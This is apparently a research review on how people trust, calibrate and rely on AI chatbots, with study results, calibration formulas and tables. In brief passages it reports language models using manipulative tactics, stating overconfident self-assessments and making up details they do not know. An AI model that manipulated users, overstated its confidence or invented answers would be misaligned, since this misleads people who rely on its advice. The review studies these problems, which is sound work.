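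Participants who ascribed more intelligence to ChatGPT followed its advice more often. For each additional ten points on the intelligence scale, the share of disagreements in which they switched to its answer rose by about three percentage points. Those who ascribed more experience to it, such as emotions, switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take memory and knowledge as signs of reliability but may see a machine with emotions as volatile or biased.

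The participants also rated whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, and about 43 per cent gave the lowest possible score. Those who gave higher scores were no more likely to switch, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The researchers calculated that the data were about fifty times more probable if there was no relation than if there was a positive one. They had planned for 200 participants and recruited more because the first results were unclear, but they registered that decision in advance. One explanation they offer is that consciousness ratings mix the two dimensions, so that opposite effects cancel out.

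Participants who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did report more trust in its advice in general, with a correlation of 0.25. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that people may express trust and yet act with more caution. But part of that gap may come from the wording of the question. The correlation was only 0.11 for trust in ChatGPT's advice on the quiz itself, which is the fairer comparison with switching. People who see a mind in ChatGPT may trust its advice on a private worry but not on a factual question such as the population of Colombia. Stated trust was also related to behaviour, as trust in the quiz advice correlated with switching at 0.58.

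The study is correlational, so it can't show that seeing ChatGPT as intelligent makes people follow its advice. Enthusiasm for technology might lead to both. It is less likely that the advice shaped the ratings, because participants rated ChatGPT about equally intelligent whether they did the ratings or the quiz first.

The ratings also didn't cover goodwill. The twenty mental states include hope, guilt and resentment, but not wanting to help. A participant who ascribed a lot of experience to ChatGPT could have thought it kind or resentful, so the weak negative result is about believing that ChatGPT has feelings, whether friendly or not.

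People's ratings of a chatbot's mind may not reflect settled beliefs either. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a five-point scale, 75 per cent placed the chatbot on the conscious side and 90 per cent on the intelligent side. But when an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. People mostly wrote about the flow of the conversation, whether the chatbot understood their point of view, and how fast it replied. Perceived consciousness may have little effect on reliance because few people think about it until a researcher asks.

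### Companion, tool or machine

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tried to change how people saw language models and tested whether this changed their reliance on them. They made three videos, each under five minutes, modelled on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, one presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and one presented them as companions with agency and intentions. In the first study, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or none, then rated language models on forty mental capacities.

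The companion video led people to rate the models higher on seven-point scales of cognitive capacities (5.0, against 4.5 in the other groups) and emotional ones (2.2, against 1.6). But people who had watched the tool video reported the most trust in the models' output (4.8), reliably more than those who had watched the companion video (4.3). This suggests that seeing more of a mind in an AI isn't enough to make people trust it more.

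Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach, after reading answers from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The companion video again led people to ascribe more of a mind to language models, but it hardly changed how often they gave the same answer as Theta. They did so 76.6 per cent of the time after the companion video and 75.8 per cent with no video, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tool and machine groups gave Theta's answer about 75 per cent of the time.

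This result rules out a large effect but not a small one. In a further analysis, participants who ascribed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, much as in the quiz about countries, but the relation was weak. Even if it were causal, a half-point increase in ascribed cognitive capacity, about what the companion video produced in the first study, would raise agreement by only one or two percentage points. An experiment of this size could easily miss an effect that small.

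Ratings of emotional capacities didn't predict reliance. Under this label, participants in the second study rated whether language models have free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, because ratings of these had gone together with ratings of emotions in the first study. So, after allowing for cognitive ratings, there was no evidence that people who credited the models with intentions and similar capacities followed Theta's answers more. But participants rated only whether the models have intentions, not whether those intentions are good.

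The machine video did affect reliance on answers that contradicted themselves. Half of Theta's answers did this, for example by giving 7 seconds at the start and 30 seconds later. All groups agreed with these answers less often, but the drop was largest among people who had watched the machine video. They agreed with 57 per cent of the contradictory answers, compared with 62 per cent for participants overall. A description of a chatbot may therefore affect how carefully people read its answers without changing their overall willingness to use them.

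### Friendly manner and good answers

Users rarely read a note about a chatbot's motives before they start, so they have to infer them largely from how it writes. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's writing directly by instructing Google's Gemini 2.0 to show a minimal, medium or maximal level of certain traits. They varied warmth (friendliness) and competence for 58 participants, and cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling) for another 57. Each participant had 18 exchanges covering all nine combinations of levels, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 after every two. The table gives the average change in ratings between the minimal and maximal levels.

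| Trait | Change in trust | Change in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No reliable change |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | +0.49 |

Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but didn't make people trust it more. This agrees with the quiz study, where people who ascribed more feelings to the AI didn't rely on it more. Because the researchers set the levels of empathy themselves, their result is better evidence about cause and effect than a correlation would be.

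Warmth is the trait closest to motive, because psychologists who study first impressions treat it as a sign of good intent as well as friendliness. It raised trust only about a quarter as much as competence did, but that comparison includes a version of the chatbot the researchers had deliberately made incompetent. Going from medium to maximal competence added only 0.34 to trust, less than the 0.54 added by going from minimal to medium warmth. When people choose among chatbots that are all reasonably competent, a friendly manner may raise trust as much as better answers do.

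Warmth may also have increased trust partly by making the chatbot seem more competent. Participants rated the warmest versions 0.40 higher for competence than the coldest ones, even though the instructions on competence were the same. The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret, because raising it from minimal to maximal increased ratings of competence by 0.80 but ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31. Participants may mainly have noticed that the replies were more useful.

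The experiment probably exaggerates how much people notice such differences, because its participants met nine versions of the chatbot in a row. They were also young, with an average age of 21, and reported their trust without having to act on it.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested a friendly manner in a larger study of 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The most humanlike version of their chatbot had a human name, used emojis and informal language, expressed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji as its avatar and kept to the facts. People rated the first version 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious.

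The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a trust game played for real incentives. In this game, a player usually decides how much money to give a partner, who may return a share or keep it all. A humanlike design didn't raise trust everywhere, and features that increased it in one country could reduce it in another. The lack of a general effect makes sense if trust depends mainly on perceived competence, which the design left unchanged. The differences between countries are less certain, because dividing 400 people per country among four versions of the chatbot leaves only about a hundred for each.

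### When people see a bad motive

Doubting a chatbot's motives may affect people more than trusting them does. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in language models. The 238 people who used the interface were less convinced that the AI had good intentions than the 250 who did not (3.51 against 5.02 on a seven-point scale). They were also less inclined to rely on its advice (3.23 against 4.24).

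This might suggest that belief in good intentions supports reliance, but the interface also changed other beliefs. People who used it rated the advice as less accurate (3.76 against 4.91) and the AI as less capable (4.09 against 5.09). People have reason to expect less accurate advice from a manipulative adviser, since advice meant to steer someone is often slanted. But because all these ratings fell together, we can't tell from the experiment how much of the drop in intended reliance came from doubts about motive alone.

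In the experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, by contrast, the warning about manipulation barely affected people's ratings of the chatbot's advice. The results may differ because people have to check a general warning for themselves, while the interface could point to the tactics themselves as evidence.

### Facts and personal advice

Quizzes are a weak test of whether believing in a chatbot's goodwill makes people rely on it more, because an adviser's motives matter most when he has a reason to mislead. Even someone who dislikes us gains little by lying about the population of Colombia, so we only need to judge whether he knows it. A woman asking whether to lend money to her brother has more reason to care what her adviser wants, and she can't look up the right answer afterwards.

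Colombatto and colleagues accept that their findings may not extend to topics such as relationships or mental health, where they suggest that how capable of emotion an AI seems may matter more than how intelligent it seems. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their questions were factual and the stakes low, whereas people increasingly turn to language models for emotional support.

Kadambi and colleagues assigned each participant to talk about either a factual topic (biology or American history) or a personal one (a healthy lifestyle or relationships). In the part of the experiment that varied warmth and competence, participants found the chatbot more humanlike on the personal topics than on the factual ones (4.09 versus 3.32). Trust didn't differ reliably, but with only about thirty people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference.

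Descriptions of GPT-3's motives also affected people's trust in it when the setting was personal, with the chatbot offering mental health support. Perhaps the descriptions mattered because people were judging a chatbot that gave advice about feelings. This is a guess, because Pataranutaporn and colleagues didn't run the same experiment with factual questions.

Reliance on personal advice is hard to measure because people may take weeks to act on it and often do so where researchers can't observe them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of real conversations show what users say next but leave out most of their private beliefs and later decisions. A researcher could instead tell half of a chatbot's users that it cares about them, then ask all the users a month later whether they made the apology or phone call it suggested.

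## How far do people's beliefs about AI depart from what it can do?

Researchers know the right answers to factual questions, which is often not the case with personal advice. They can therefore ask people how likely each of an AI's answers is to be correct, and compare those estimates with which answers were correct. People can misjudge how often the AI is right overall, or fail to tell its good answers from its bad ones, and researchers measure these two mistakes separately.

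### Calibration and discrimination

Expected calibration error (ECE) covers the first mistake. A researcher sorts a person's judgements into bins by confidence, so that all those between 70 and 80 per cent, for example, go together. For each bin she takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring the sign. She then averages the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

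$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of judgements, $n_m$ the number in bin $m$, and $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. A perfectly calibrated person scores zero.

The second measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve shows how many right and wrong answers lie above each possible cut-off in confidence. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

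$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

There are $N_{+}$ right answers, with confidence $C_i$, and $N_{-}$ wrong ones, with confidence $C_j$. The function $I$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a user reads 100 answers and is 90 per cent sure of each, but only 60 are right. All her judgements fall in one bin, so her calibration error is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 2,400 pairs, all tied on confidence, so her AUC is 0.5. If she had time to check only ten answers, her confidence would not help her choose which ones.

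If she learned that the AI is right 60 per cent of the time and put her confidence in every answer at 60 per cent, her calibration error would fall to zero but her AUC would stay at 0.5. Another user might have 95 per cent confidence in all the right answers and 75 per cent in all the wrong ones. His calibration error would be 0.33, slightly worse than hers was at first, but his AUC would be 1. He would be better off in practice, because he could find every mistake by checking the answers he was less sure of.

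### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied both measures to 301 people in the United States. Each person read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study used three models that are now old. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o-mini answered short trivia questions.

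The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users normally don't see. On multiple-choice questions, the model assigns a probability to each letter from A to D, and the researchers used the probability of the letter it chose. For trivia, they gave the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's. The "matched wording" rows in the table come from a second experiment, described below.

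| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, usual explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model's own confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: people, usual explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: people, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
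| Accuracy on the questions people saw | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Accuracy on the full question set | 63% | 51% | 85% |

With the usual explanations, the calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM 2, mostly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o-mini it was only 0.02. The discrimination gap was substantial for all three, at 0.16, 0.14 and 0.19 in the same order. People would have favoured a right answer over a wrong one about six times in ten, while the model's own probabilities would have been higher for the right answer at least seven times in ten. People who thought they knew the subject did little better. Among those who judged GPT-3.5's answers, people who rated their expertise above 50 per cent had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, and chance could explain the difference.

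People were more confident in answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) than in those with short ones (34 words), and least confident when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons a model explains doubtful answers so persuasively. Raters tend to prefer detailed explanations, so training may encourage them whether or not the answer is sound. Alternatively, once the model has produced an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

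### How much of the overestimate comes from the questions?

The last two rows of the table complicate the main result. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high. This is a sensible way to study discrimination, since people need some doubtful answers to detect, but it gave participants far more hard questions than a random draw would have. GPT-4o-mini answered 85 per cent of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63 per cent of the questions participants saw.

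People's average confidence can't exceed the model's accuracy by more than the calibration error, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel in that measure. For GPT-4o-mini, average confidence was at most about 80 per cent (63 per cent accuracy plus a calibration error of 16.5 points). If people had been equally confident on the full set, they would have underestimated the model by at least five points. They would probably have been more confident, though, because they would have recognised more of the correct answers. So the trivia result gives little reason to think that people overestimate GPT-4o-mini on ordinary trivia.

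The same argument doesn't account for people's overestimate of PaLM 2. The model was right on 50 per cent of the questions they saw and 51 per cent of the full set, so the selection barely changed its accuracy. GPT-3.5 lies in between, with a difference of eight points. People therefore seem to have overestimated the two weaker models, but no single figure for the overestimate would apply to other models or other sets of questions.

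### Matching the words to the confidence

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the models' actual confidence in the answer. People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant a probability of at most 0.65 for "not sure" and above 0.75 for "sure". Calibration and discrimination were both better among these judgements than with the usual explanations.

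This was a simulation, so nobody actually used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better than it is. The improvement doesn't depend entirely on that choice. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the AUC was 0.649, both still better than with the usual explanations.

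Asking a model to express doubt in its explanation can change the argument as well as the tone. In one case, GPT-3.5 was supposed to express doubt about answer A, which was correct, but concluded that the answer was D. People may therefore have responded to the reasoning rather than to the words "not sure". In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their usual explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar, which makes it more likely that the expression of doubt itself matters.

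Judging the model's answers better didn't make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one, though someone outside the experiment could look it up.

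### Can users rely on a model's stated confidence?

Most users can't read a model's internal probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. To test how accurate the answers are, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to identify 20 rough sketches and to estimate their own scores before and after. Gemini 1.5 Flash played 30 times and recognised an average of 0.93 sketches. It predicted beforehand that it would get 10.03 right, and afterwards it raised its estimate to 14.40. People recognised an average of 12.38 and afterwards estimated 12.87, which was more accurate than their prediction beforehand.

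Gemini was an extreme case. On a quiz of 22 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 averaged 16.16 correct answers and estimated 15.06, so it was slightly underconfident. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are better read as history than as a guide to current chatbots.

Later measurements show a more regular pattern. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, the newest of them from 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models estimated the age at which a person would die, given only the person's sex and an age already reached. They put the chance of being within one year at 34.2 per cent, when it was actually 9.6 per cent. Models that reason at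 length before answering were better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150.

Psychologists have long known about this hard-easy effect in people, and it may need no special explanation. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will fall less than accuracy as questions get harder. The same reasoning applies to a person judging a chatbot, which is another reason to expect large overestimates when researchers select many hard questions, as Steyvers and colleagues did.

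*ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes models from early 2026 and measures calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103. A human tester was right only 70.5 per cent of the time yet scored 0.105, which placed in the top three. One tester can't represent people in general, but the result shows that a less accurate adviser can indicate its own reliability almost as usefully as a more accurate one.

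When a user asks a model to check an answer, the verdict may depend on whose answer it appears to be. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they came from the user but as high as 60 per cent when they came from the model. So asking "Are you sure?" may be a weaker test than pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking whether it is right.

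*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that models overestimated their ability to complete multi-step tasks and stayed overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in that part of the study, became much less overconfident as it progressed. All these studies measure what models report about themselves, but users' beliefs also depend on how they interpret those reports.

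### Confidence that people read into a machine

People attribute confidence to a machine even when it expresses none. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, had participants watch an agent decide which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, participants rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. They believed they were watching another person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the same rules generated both agents' choices and response times.

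People rated the robot as more confident than the person (an average of 54 against 46). The difference persisted when the researchers called the machine a computer algorithm and showed no picture of it (57 against 48). It was smaller in a quiz about the populations of countries (63 against 59), and there was no overall difference when the task was to recognise emotions in faces.

This pattern suggests that people start from a belief about what machines are good at. To test that, Colombatto and Fleming had participants watch two algorithms, one right 79 per cent of the time and the other 54 per cent. The researchers then made the two equally accurate. Participants still rated the formerly better one as more confident (59 against 55). The effect is small, but because the researchers created the difference in belief themselves, it is good evidence that such beliefs affect how confident people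 think an algorithm is.

The belief also influenced choices. In another experiment, participants could change their answer after seeing advice that contradicted it. The odds of changing it were about four times as high when the advice seemed to come from an algorithm rather than a person, although both sources were equally accurate.

None of these agents was a chatbot or wrote anything. Thinking a machine is confident is also different from thinking it is right, although participants rated the machines as more competent in most of the experiments. The findings on speed may still matter for chatbots. Participants took a quick response as a sign of confidence, which is reasonable with people, who hesitate when they are unsure. But a chatbot's speed can depend on the length of its reply or how busy the company's servers are.

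When a system expresses confidence, people often take it at face value. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) found that participants were more likely to accept recommendations given with high confidence, including incorrect ones, and tended to reject even accurate advice given with low confidence. A developer who made every reply more hesitant could therefore lead people to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice.

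A confident AI doesn't always persuade people, however. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Monaro, 2026), people used a model's predictions to judge whether someone was lying. They went against the model more often when it was more confident, especially when it predicted a lie, giving the benefit of the doubt to the accused person rather than the AI. They did so partly because they overestimated how well people detect lies. Monaro also points to the social consequences of accusing someone and to people's tendency to assume that others are telling the truth.

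### From one answer to the next task

People often have to decide whether to give an AI a task before they have seen it try anything similar. The tenant could see that the chatbot wrote a good letter, and he may have concluded that it also knew the law. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule behind such conclusions the human generalization function. They write it as $b(x \mid x', f)$, the probability a person assigns to model $f$ answering question $x$ correctly after seeing its answer to another question, $x'$.

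Researchers measured how seeing a language model answer one question changes people's expectations about another. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including school subjects, law and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the response to one didn't change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to pick out pairs where it would, and used more of those.

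People's expectations were fairly predictable, and many would have been sensible about a person. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered a question about the marginal propensity to consume but then failed a short sum, which a person who could answer the first question would surely get right. It also tracked the players' positions in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording. In both cases, people who had seen the first answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

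This is how a stronger model can do worse on the tasks people choose for it. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance in use as

$$\sum_{x} h(x \mid f)\; t(x, f(x))$$

where $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of a person's requests that consist of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark keeps the questions fixed, so a model that gets more of them right must score higher. But people choose their questions partly by what they think the model can do, so a change in the model can change $h$ as well as $t$.

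In one example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user gives the first model only arithmetic questions, and it answers them all correctly. She sees the second solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. It gets a third of them wrong. But it also answers her multivariable calculus questions, which the first model could not do, so whether she is worse off depends on how much the wrong answers harm her.

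Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best (0.569) and the small model Alpaca worst (0.466). For a user who requires 99 per cent, misplaced confidence lowers the score much more, and GPT-4 scored worst (0.379) and Alpaca best (0.392).

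The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it sounds. The scores for the cautious user differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The expectations also came from BERT, which had been trained on people's answers. The calculus example shows that a stronger model can do worse in use, but these scores don't establish that GPT-4 did.

### When people underestimate AI

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows that people may overestimate or underestimate how well an AI's general power carries over to a task. A worker who overestimates this will put in less effort and check less. As an example of underestimation, the paper cites a 2015 study in which people avoided an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

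Rapid progress is another reason to expect underestimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reviews predictions of how AI systems would score on standard tests. In one case the best system reached 50.3 per cent, a result forecasters had thought very unlikely. Experts had underestimated progress by even more than the forecasters. These predictions show that people who follow the field closely can still underestimate its progress. They were about future systems, though, so they don't show that the same people misjudged the systems they were already using.

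An accurate belief about AI can also become wrong as the technology improves. Suppose a teacher tests a chatbot on her subject, finds that it gets 60 per cent of questions right, and never tests it again. Two years later its successor gets 90 per cent right. If she still expects 60 per cent, her calibration error has gone from zero to 0.30. That is as large as the error of the user who was 90 per cent sure of everything, but hers is an underestimate.

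People may find an AI system's old mistakes especially hard to forget. The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on people's judgements predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's expectations 46 per cent of the time and a right answer 32 per cent. It also predicted that people who saw a failure on an easy question would expect less on a hard one. This inference works well for people, who seldom master chemistry without knowing their colours, but a language model can fail at an easy task and still do difficult ones. Someone who remembers a chatbot's silly mistake could therefore dismiss its successor for tasks the newer system does well.

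*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites earlier research in which people asked for advice less often when they were sure of their own ability, and more often when they were sure of the quality of the advice. If the same holds for chatbots, people with a low opinion of them will consult them less and so have fewer chances to see them improve.

A chatbot's own caution could also lead people to underestimate it. Michael and colleagues found that models are underconfident on easy tests, and as models improve, more of what people ask becomes easy for them. A user who takes "I'm fairly sure" literally may then trust the answer too little. Matching the wording to the model's confidence wouldn't help then, because that confidence is itself too low.

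Repeated use corrects either mistake only if people learn which answers were right. The tenant will find out about the thirty days if his landlord writes back with the correct limit. If the landlord pays without comment, the tenant will probably think better of the chatbot, whether or not it was right about the law.

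## Do people keep trusting an AI that gives wrong answers?

Researchers can study how people respond to an AI's mistakes by secretly making it give wrong answers and counting how often people follow them.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people gave 9,593 answers to puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to the AI could open a chat with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, or ignore it. Hidden prompts made the model give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation either way.

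In the first experiment, held in a laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the AI. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the AI solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, which is 25 percentage points more and 14 fewer than people working alone (the abstract gives 15 for the drop). People with the AI never opened the chat on nearly half of the puzzles, and these averages include those puzzles. When they consulted the AI, they adopted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

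Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a defined task, such as doing a sum on a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest. But researchers can't tell how much scrutiny people gave the AI's answers just by counting how many they adopted. A participant who read the explanation, thought about it and found it convincing is counted the same as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation.

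The AI's wrong answers were also ones people tend to reach on their own. Participants working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who "followed" the faulty AI had probably already thought of the same answer and took the chat as confirmation. The 14-point fall is therefore better evidence of harm than the 80 per cent figure.

Few people seem to have noticed that anything was wrong. Participants who had the AI were more confident in their answers than those without it (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), and those who happened to get more faulty answers were not reliably less confident. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its mistakes, and each standard deviation of extra trust multiplied the odds of doing so by about 3.5. However, they filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so a session that seemed to go well may have raised their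 trust scores.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the one puzzle each participant had to solve without the AI, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The limit didn't make people rely on the AI more. Those with the limit consulted it on 50 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 54 per cent for those without, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72 against 75 per cent).

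The AI could still make up for the lack of time. When it was right, hurried people who consulted it at least twice were 71 per cent accurate, more than double the accuracy of hurried people working alone. When it was wrong, they were 12 per cent accurate.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20 per cent. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92 against 88 per cent), so they had become more discerning, not just warier. But they still followed over half of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effects of the money and the feedback, because the same people got both. It was also so short that someone who consulted the AI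 on half the puzzles would have seen it fail only once or twice.

Averaging over the AI's right and wrong answers shows how much access to it cost people overall.

| Group | Accuracy without the AI | Accuracy with the AI available |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 46% | 51% |
| Second, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 39% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42% | 50% |
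| Third, reward and feedback | 64% | 63% |

People who used an AI that was wrong half the time were about as accurate as they were without it, or slightly more accurate. On puzzles that people usually get wrong, correct advice can fix more answers than wrong advice can spoil. The rewarded participants gained nothing, because they would have solved most of the puzzles themselves. The comparison is rough in the last two experiments, where each person's score without the AI comes from a single puzzle. Even so, it is hard to argue from these totals that people would have been better off ignoring the AI.

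### Advice that is nearly always wrong

Following an AI is harder to defend if it almost never helps. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this case with questions that a model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Few texts mention such details, so the model tended to make them up. Participants could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank.

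All five experiments used the same six questions. In the first, participants could ask the model directly. In the later ones, they saw answers the model had already given. These appeared on request, except in the last experiment, where they appeared automatically. When money was at stake, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

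| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live model | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b, recorded answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money, automatic advice | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
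| 4, money, automatic advice | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 per cent is the largest of the eight and the one that made the news. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reported it alongside a fall in accuracy from 27 to 9 per cent and a rise in confidence from 30 to 76 per cent, but no single experiment produced all three results. The researchers asked about confidence only in experiment 2, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17 to 1 per cent. They suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

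Money made participants more careful with the AI. In experiment 3, those with money at stake asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others, and they answered more questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that the increase would be smaller when they had the AI. Instead, where money had an effect, it was about as large with the AI as without it. Even with money at stake, people with the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

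They argue that this fall can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegation is sensible depends on what a person could know at the time. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$0.10\,p - 0.10\,(1-p) = 0.20\,p - 0.10$$

dollars, which is more than nothing whenever $p$ is above one half. A participant who thought that the AI was right 70 per cent of the time ought to have answered every question. She could not have known that the researchers had picked the questions because the model failed them. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to those models would have had some reason to expect good answers.

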